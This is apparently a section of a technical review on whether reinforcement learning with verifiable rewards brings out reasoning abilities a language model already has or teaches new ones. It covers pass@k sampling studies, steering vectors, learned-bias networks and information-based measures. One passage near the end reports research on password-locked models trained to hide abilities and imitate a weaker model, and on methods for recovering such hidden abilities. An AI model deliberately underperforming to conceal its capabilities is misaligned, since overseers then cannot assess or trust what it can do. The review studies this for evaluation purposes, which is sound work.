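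Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) make the boldest recent claim of expansion in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Their method targets problems on which every rollout fails, which ordinary RLVR cannot use. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers per problem to find the limit of what the model could solve. They then fine-tuned it on 20 to 43 teacher-written solutions to problems near that limit and continued with GRPO.

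Across five models and three benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. This is at most indirect evidence against the elicitation claim, because the new solutions may have come from the teacher. The study doesn't include a model trained only on the teacher's solutions, which is the comparison needed to show what reinforcement learning added.

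There are also reasons to doubt the scores. The main results give Qwen2.5-7B a pass@1 of 63.9 on MATH500 after the curriculum, but the appendix lists 46.1 and gives 63.9 as pass@2. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B starts with a pass@1 of only 15.2 on the same test. Wen and colleagues trusted this model to judge olympiad-level reasoning, so a length limit or a problem with reading its answers probably lowered the score. Some of the gain at k = 256 may then come from the model learning to finish its solutions or to present them in a readable form.

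Ordinary RLVR sometimes expanded coverage in the same study. It raised Qwen3-8B from 12.2 to 36.7 on AIME 2025 at k = 256, more than the curriculum did, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 73.6 to 55.4 on MATH500. Neither effect is visible in the average of −0.5. Qwen3-8B also started from an implausibly low score, so the same doubt applies to its rise.

### Gains and losses on individual problems

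During training, a model can learn to solve some new problems and lose the ability to solve others while its average pass@k stays flat or falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model failed in all 256 attempts. Ordinary RLVR made some of them solvable, both among problems similar to the training set and on a separate benchmark, but over time the model failed more and more problems it had been able to solve. The paper argues that a falling average does not rule out that training made new problems solvable.

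Chance can produce some of these gains. A model that solves a problem 0.3 percent of the time has a 46 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 54 percent chance of succeeding at least once in another 256 attempts. After 256 failures, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. To count new abilities, researchers would have to sample the base model again on the problems it failed and subtract the ones it then solves.

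Other recent work studies how training lowers pass@k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the reversal at large k to problems that the base model solved only occasionally and the trained model no longer solves. Its remedy worked mostly by preserving the ability to solve those problems, though the tests covered one model family and two mathematics benchmarks. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, from October 2026, argues that each gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k, and derives a limit on how often the base and trained models' curves can cross. Any such loss need not show up in a benchmark average, since RLOO raised both pass@1 and pass@k on MATH500 in Yue and colleagues' experiment.

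*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) examines models' internal representations and concludes that training changes the final distribution over outputs but leaves the representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. This is consistent with the elicitation claim for arithmetic, but the representation of errors is only one part of mathematical reasoning.

Together, the sampling studies support a modest form of the elicitation claim. Short RLVR runs mostly make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, and the model often loses the ability to find some rare solutions. The strongest evidence of new abilities is Wen and colleagues' result on AIME 2025, which relies on an automated judge.

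### The missing curves for steering vectors

A search found no published pass@k curves for models with RL-trained steering vectors. The steering papers compare average accuracy, which is close to pass@1, and two methods can have the same average accuracy while solving different problems.

Such an experiment would need curves for the base model, the model with vectors and the fully fine-tuned model on the same recent problems, and a list of the problems each one solved. If full fine-tuning reliably solved problems that neither of the others solved in 1,024 attempts, those would be the best candidates for abilities that a constant vector cannot bring out. If the vectors matched full fine-tuning at k = 1 but kept more of the base model's rare solutions, they would be the better choice for anyone who can sample many answers and check them. But the vectors might lose the same solutions as full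 fine-tuning, since constant vectors reduced the variety of outputs in Meral and colleagues' image generators as much as full reinforcement learning did.

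## Whether a small sufficient change shows that the ability was already there

Steering vectors come close to full fine-tuning on most of the tested models, and TinyLoRA gets most of the gain from a few hundred numbers. Several groups conclude that such small changes must bring out abilities the model already had. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Fixed vectors recover most of the gain from reinforcement learning.
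2. A fixed vector can only amplify what the model already computes.
3. The recovered gain therefore comes from amplifying existing abilities.
4. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly elicits existing abilities.

Sinii and colleagues adopted the second step as a working assumption but did not mention it in the conclusion of their workshop paper. Researchers usually interpret computed steering vectors the same way. This makes sense for computed vectors because each is the difference between two average states that the model reaches. A trained vector, however, can point in any direction that raises the reward.

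"Amplify" also describes some of the methods better than others. TinyLoRA comes closest, since it builds its change to a weight matrix from that matrix's own largest parts. Steering vectors have no such restriction. Cai and colleagues' vectors lay almost entirely in low-variance directions, so they did not simply turn up the model's most variable features.

### Adding a constant is different from amplifying

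Suppose a model represents "this step needs checking" by the size of its hidden state along some direction. Amplifying that feature by a factor of two would turn a value of 3 into 6 and leave a value of 0 unchanged. A steering vector that adds 2 turns the 3 into 5 and the 0 into 2, so it switches the feature on at tokens where the model had it off.

A single artificial neuron shows what this can do. Take a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and frozen weights of 1:

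output = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + b)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Only the bias b can change.

| Inputs | b = 0 | b = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 |

With b = 0, the output is positive when at least one input is 1, so the unit computes OR. With b = −1, it is positive only when both are 1, so the unit computes AND.

AND was arguably latent in the original unit. The unit already added its inputs, and the sum is 2 only when both are 1, so the necessary information was there. But no one could have seen the unit behave like AND by watching when it switched on. Both descriptions are accurate, and which one matters depends on what "latent" means.

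No bias makes this unit compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is 1, because the output never falls as the sum rises. Two such units can do it together. Let S be the sum of the inputs and combine the units with frozen weights of 1 and −2:

output = ReLU(S + b₁) − 2 · ReLU(S + b₂)

If both biases are 0, the output is 0, −1 or −2. Changing b₂ to −1 gives 0, 1 and 0 for sums of 0, 1 and 2, which is XOR. Neither unit can compute XOR alone, and the change weakened one of them. The units were already there, but the change made them work together in a new way.

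A steering vector can move thresholds like this in a transformer. Ignoring attention and normalisation, the next MLP receives

W₁(h + s) + b₁ = W₁h + (b₁ + W₁s)

so adding s to the hidden state shifts the bias of every unit in that MLP.

Two results from earlier sections show that constant vectors can add something the model lacked, so the claim that a vector can only amplify what is already there is too strong as a general rule. In one, training a vector made a language model treat "City 12345" as London. The model had learned about London in pretraining, but it could not have learned the codename's meaning there. In the image experiments, fitted vectors reproduced much of the likeness of six invented people. Neither task involved mathematical reasoning.

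### What biases can do in a random network

Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, studied an extreme case, in which the frozen weights have learned nothing at all. Their basic network has one hidden layer:

y(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ · ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The program draws every a and w at random, and training adjusts only the biases. Williams and colleagues prove that, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, a wide enough network of this kind can approximate the function to any desired accuracy, with probability as close to 1 as desired.

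The proof relies on switching units off. A small network with trained weights can approximate the function, and a sufficiently large random network will by chance contain a group of units whose parameters nearly match the small network's. Very negative biases silence all the other units, so only the matching group affects the output.

The theorem's bound on width is 8.34 trillion random units for copying a network with one input, three hidden units and one output. The small network has nine parameters, and the figure corresponds to a 1 in 22 chance that each random value lands close enough. All nine then match about once in 22⁹, or 1.2 trillion, attempts. Each attempt uses three units, and a 90 percent chance of success takes about 2.3 times as many attempts, which gives the 8.3 trillion. Williams and colleagues call the bound very weak and treat the theorem as a proof that such a network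 exists, with no practical guidance on its size.

In practice, far smaller networks worked. Williams and colleagues used a network with 32,000 hidden units and one set of random weights, and trained only a separate set of biases for each of seven image-classification tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits or items of clothing. On most of the tasks, it did about as well as fully trained networks of the same size, with 32,000 trained numbers instead of about 25 million. Learning only which random units to switch off worked nearly as well as training the biases. A network of 10,000 units trained this way scored 91.9 percent on digit recognition, compared with 93.4 percent with trained biases.

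If an ability counts as already present whenever learned biases can produce it, then digit recognition was already present in a network with random weights. By that standard, a wide enough random network has every ability that a network can represent, and the elicitation claim gives no information about what a model learned in pretraining. Counting trained parameters does not avoid this problem, because a full set of vectors for Qwen2.5-7B has three times as many numbers as Williams and colleagues needed for each image task.

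The theorem does not show that steering vectors can teach Qwen or Llama any arbitrary behavior, because these models have a fixed size. Williams and colleagues found that in a recurrent network of fixed size, which feeds its own output back in, the initial weights limited what the biases could do. The network learned to produce a particular oscillation only if its random weights were large enough. Fully trained networks with the same number of trained parameters did not have this limitation.

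Steering vectors also control the units less precisely. One MLP in Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 hidden units, but a steering vector has only 4,096 numbers, so it cannot set each unit's threshold separately. A very large vector would make the rest of the hidden state very small when the next layer normalises the sum. The theorem guarantees only that suitable biases exist, whereas training has to find the right vector from rewards.

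Pretrained weights, however, contain far more useful computations than random weights do. A constant shift may only need to connect a few that pretraining never connected, so new combinations are more plausible in a pretrained model than in a random one.

### The argument from 26 bytes

A better version of the argument is based on how little information the update contains. The smallest update in TinyLoRA's headline results is 13 numbers of two bytes each, or 208 bits. That seems far too little to hold a method for solving word problems, so the method must be in the frozen weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and needs only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions.

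The instruction "Check each step carefully." takes up 26 bytes in plain text, at one byte per character. It would help someone who knows arithmetic but makes careless mistakes, but not someone who has never learned to add. On this reading, the 13 numbers work like the instruction, and the ability to do arithmetic comes from the frozen model.

But 26 bytes can also hold a line of code in the programming language Python:

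`sum(n*n for n in range(9))`

One line of Python can add the squares of the numbers from 0 to 8. Python supplies nearly everything the line needs, including multiplication, addition and loops, but it has no built-in command for adding squares. A small update could similarly combine a model's existing operations to do something the model did not do before.

The information argument therefore gives good reason to think that the frozen weights already contained the *components* of the ability, but it doesn't show whether the model had ever used them together.

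Full sets of steering vectors weaken even the first part, because they can hold much more information. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured how much random token data an adapter could store, and reported at least 2 bits per trained parameter on Qwen2.5-1.5B. At that rate, the 13 numbers would hold about 26 bits, while the 100,352 numbers in a set of vectors for Qwen2.5-7B would hold about 200,000 bits (25 kilobytes), or roughly 4,000 words of plain English. That is enough for a short manual of methods, although reinforcement learning may be unable to store one there.

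The argument is therefore strongest for the 13-number update, but the size of its gain is uncertain because the baseline is doubtful. The evidence for a large gain is better for the 392-number update, which takes up 784 bytes.

### Measuring how much a model learns

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to separate eliciting from teaching by counting the bits a model absorbs during training. They start from the fact that a model which assigns probability p to the correct label needs −log₂ p bits to encode it. A label with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs 10. Their measure is

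excess description length = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the number of bits needed to encode the i-th training label with the model just before it trains on that example, and L is the final model's average number of bits per label on new examples. If four labels take 10, 4, 2 and 2 bits and L is 2, the excess is 8 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 10 bits. The excess is the information that the model learned from the data and can use on new examples. Random labels give an excess near zero, because memorising them does not help predict new ones.

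Donoway and colleagues point out that a latent ability and a missing one can look identical before training, since the model fails the test either way. The amount of information needed to reach a good score may distinguish them. *Bits That Count* applied this measure to several model families and to tasks that included arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes took only a single example. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model had relevant prior knowledge.

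This is the best support for reading a small sufficient update as a sign of elicitation, because the researchers varied what the model knew instead of defining elicitation as whatever a small update can do. However, the measure needs a correct label for every training example, so it would have to change before anyone could apply it to rewards. It is also unclear how the measure would classify a new combination of familiar operations. Selecting one of 1,000 equally likely rules takes only about 10 bits, even if the model has never followed that rule before.

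The number of trained parameters is a rougher guide to whether the ability was already there. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovers 95 percent. A random network learned to classify images through training of the 32,000 biases, a number also in the tens of thousands. An update of that size can therefore add a new ability or elicit an existing one, depending on the task and on what the frozen weights already do.

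### Three meanings of "latent"

Researchers use the word "latent" for at least three different things. They may mean that the model occasionally shows an ability in ordinary samples, that some prompt brings it out, or that a small change to the model does. The experiments in the previous sections test different meanings.

| Meaning of "latent" | Main tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model samples correct solutions now and then | Repeated sampling, majority votes | The base model solves most of what the trained model solves, with disputed exceptions on AIME |
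| A prompt brings the ability out | Adding "To" to the prompt, giving worked examples | Large gains on easier problems, smaller ones on harder problems |
| A small update brings the ability out | Steering vectors, TinyLoRA | Most of the gain on most models |

The elicitation claim is that training makes an existing ability more reliable, so the ability must already appear in some ordinary samples. The steering scores directly measure only whether a small update is enough, and the AND unit shows why that does not establish the claim. Changing one number makes the unit compute AND, but the original unit would never do so, even if it were run a million times.

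Du and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding but right after reinforcement learning. They then sampled 64 answers per problem from the model from before this training, and it solved all 29 at least once. On average, 23.5 percent of attempts were right, and the chance of at least one success was 60 percent with four attempts and 91 percent with 16. Training therefore made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. But these are grade-school problems that the model was already close to solving, and Du and colleagues do not report the same test for harder ones.

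With rewards of 0 and 1, RLVR depends on the model already succeeding sometimes, whether it trains a few vectors or every weight, so this dependence is not evidence about the size of the update.

Worked examples in the prompt brought an untrained model close to its trained version on GSM8K but left it 16 points behind on MATH-500. When Du and colleagues gave the trained model the same examples, its MATH-500 score fell from 61.4 to 45.0 percent, almost exactly the untrained model's 45.2. The examples may have forced both models into a style that works badly on hard problems, so a better prompt might raise the untrained model's score.

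The examples and the training also change the model in partly similar ways. Du and colleagues compared how each shifted the directions in their sparse autoencoder and found a correlation of 0.46. The overlap was greatest among the directions that both weakened.

Other experiments show that an ability can be present in one of the three senses but absent in another. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, so a prompt can bring out an ability that ordinary samples are meant to hide. *The Elicitation Game* tested ways of recovering deliberately hidden abilities and found that prompting worked on multiple-choice questions where activation steering failed. Because these models were built to hide their abilities, they do not show how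 often this happens naturally. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park et al., 2024) studied models trained on small artificial datasets and suggests that generative models can acquire abilities that simple prompts do not reveal, even without deliberate hiding.

A model can also show an ability in ordinary samples that is hard to bring out by steering. Du and colleagues chose arithmetic directions partly because they were strongly active in the model's rare correct solutions before reinforcement learning, but steering with them recovered little of the gain from that training.

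Finding relevant information inside a model is weaker evidence than any of these. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe, a game small enough to list every position. They also showed the models boards that cannot occur in a legal game. A simple classifier could perfectly separate these from legal boards using the models' hidden states, but the models did not act on this information and kept choosing moves as if the boards were legal.

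The same study found that reinforcement learning made the hidden states in the middle layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter model vary more with how far the game had progressed and less with whose turn it was. Strategic situations, such as having to block the opponent, remained much less prominent. Nagar and Tan conclude that training only changed which of these concepts dominate, without adding or removing information about them.

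The untrained models probably misunderstood the task, which may be why their scores look less like elicitation. With the required answer format forced on them, they chose the best move in 0.4 to 8 percent of positions, compared with 27 to 76 percent after training. Their scores before training were far below chance, since a player choosing legal moves at random would be right about 39 percent of the time in positions with at least five legal moves, and more often in positions with fewer. Perhaps the models were confused because the task numbers O's moves from 10 to 18. Forcing the answer format would not fix that confusion, so some of the gain may come from learning the notation.

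### From equal scores to equal learning

Even if the vectors brought out only existing abilities, full fine-tuning might still add new ones. Two models that each solve 80 of 100 problems could fail on entirely different ones and so disagree on 40. Cai and colleagues' orthogonal vectors show that clearly different changes to one model can produce similar scores. Researchers could compare which problems each method solves and check whether the two trained models respond similarly to new prompts and subjects.

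The part of the gain that vectors don't recover may also be the important part. If full fine-tuning adds 15 points to an average score and vectors recover 90 percent of that gain, the average doesn't show whether the missing 1.5 points are noise or a few hard problems that require a new ability.

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, provide evidence that a small part of an update can match the whole on mathematics and still differ elsewhere. They took the change that reinforcement learning made to each weight matrix, ΔW, and split it with a singular value decomposition. They kept only the largest part and rescaled it to the size of the full change:

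ΔW′ = (‖ΔW‖ / ‖σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ‖) · σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

Earlier research had found that this part alone gives nearly the same reasoning performance. Ye and colleagues tested how it affects other abilities. The table compares one of their models with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which appears to be its starting point.

| Test | Before training | Full update | Largest part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 78.7 | 78.2 | 74.6 |
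| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.6 | 74.3 | 71.2 |
| Harder knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 45.0 | 52.9 | 49.6 |
| Safety (SafetyBench) | 78.3 | 77.4 | 73.2 |

On three of the four tests, the largest part of the update alone leaves the model worse than it was before training, while the full update does almost no harm. The smaller parts seem to offset damage that the largest one causes. On MMLU-Pro, the largest part keeps 4.6 of the 7.9 points gained with the full update. The pattern is similar for three other models trained by reinforcement learning, including one with 32 billion parameters. Across all four models, 15 of the 16 scores fall, by 2.6 to 7.2 points.

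Ye and colleagues conclude that the smaller parts protect the model's other abilities. But the largest part makes up little of the original update, and they had to enlarge it considerably, which could cause some of the damage. Adding random changes of the same size and form would show how much harm comes from size alone.

Steering vectors may not have these side effects, since they are trained separately rather than extracted from a larger update. Sinii and colleagues tested theirs only on mathematics, so the gains they recovered do not measure any changes full fine-tuning made in other subjects.

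Some of what full fine-tuning learns may be useless, which would make the vectors' shortfall less important. Ye and colleagues also trained models on Countdown, a number puzzle, and every ten steps discarded all but the largest part of the accumulated change. These models earned clearly lower rewards during training than fully trained ones but scored almost as well on the test. Full fine-tuning had apparently learned things about the training problems that did not help with new ones.

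### Larger models and longer runs

Most of the models in the steering experiments have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and Sinii and colleagues' original training run had roughly 315 updates. But people who conclude that RLVR mostly elicits existing abilities usually mean to include the much larger runs behind leading reasoning models.

The gains in those runs can be much larger. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning raised its model's score on AIME 2024 by 62 points, while Sinii and colleagues' vectors raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's greedy score on the same test by 2.2 points. The models and measurement methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but a method that reproduces most of a small improvement may not reproduce most of a large one.

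Morris and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best score. But they used the same tasks for every model, and grade-school problems are easier for larger models. Developers usually train stronger models on harder problems, which may require larger updates.

Longer training also makes more information available. In the follow-up study, each update used 2,048 rollouts, so 315 updates would provide at most about 645,000 bits of reward. That is more than the 200,000 bits that the vectors for Qwen2.5-7B would hold at 2 bits per number, yet the vectors nearly matched full fine-tuning, presumably because the model learned the same few things from most of the rewards. A run 100 times as long could provide up to 64 million bits, but it is unknown whether the model would learn 100 times as much from it or mostly the same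 things again.

Du and colleagues' longer run gives a small indication that short runs can make reinforcement learning look more like formatting than it would after longer training. They traced the plateau in their first run to the learning rate, which the training program had gradually lowered towards zero. When they continued for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, the model began to improve again, and the share of problems it solved, counting answers in any format, rose by about 11 percentage points.

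That result comes from one model with 1.5 billion parameters. When Du and colleagues examined models with 3 and 7 billion, the directions that training strengthened most again responded to formatting such as paragraph breaks. But their attempts to show that particular directions *cause* the larger models' performance were inconclusive. Gains in correctness also depended on the starting model, with a base mathematics model improving by 10 to 15 points and its instruction-tuned version improving little.

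Evidence from larger models and longer runs is sparse and mixed. On the harder tests, timed steering recovered less of the gap for the 32-billion-parameter model than for the smallest models, and accounts of the much longer ProRL runs conflict. Neither study trained constant vectors on the reward.

No published experiment appears to have compared training steering vectors with training all the weights over thousands of steps, or on a model with more than 14 billion parameters. If the vectors stopped improving while full fine-tuning continued to gain on new problems, a constant shift would adequately describe only the early part of training. The later gains could still be elicitation, so researchers would also need to apply the repeated-sampling test to them.
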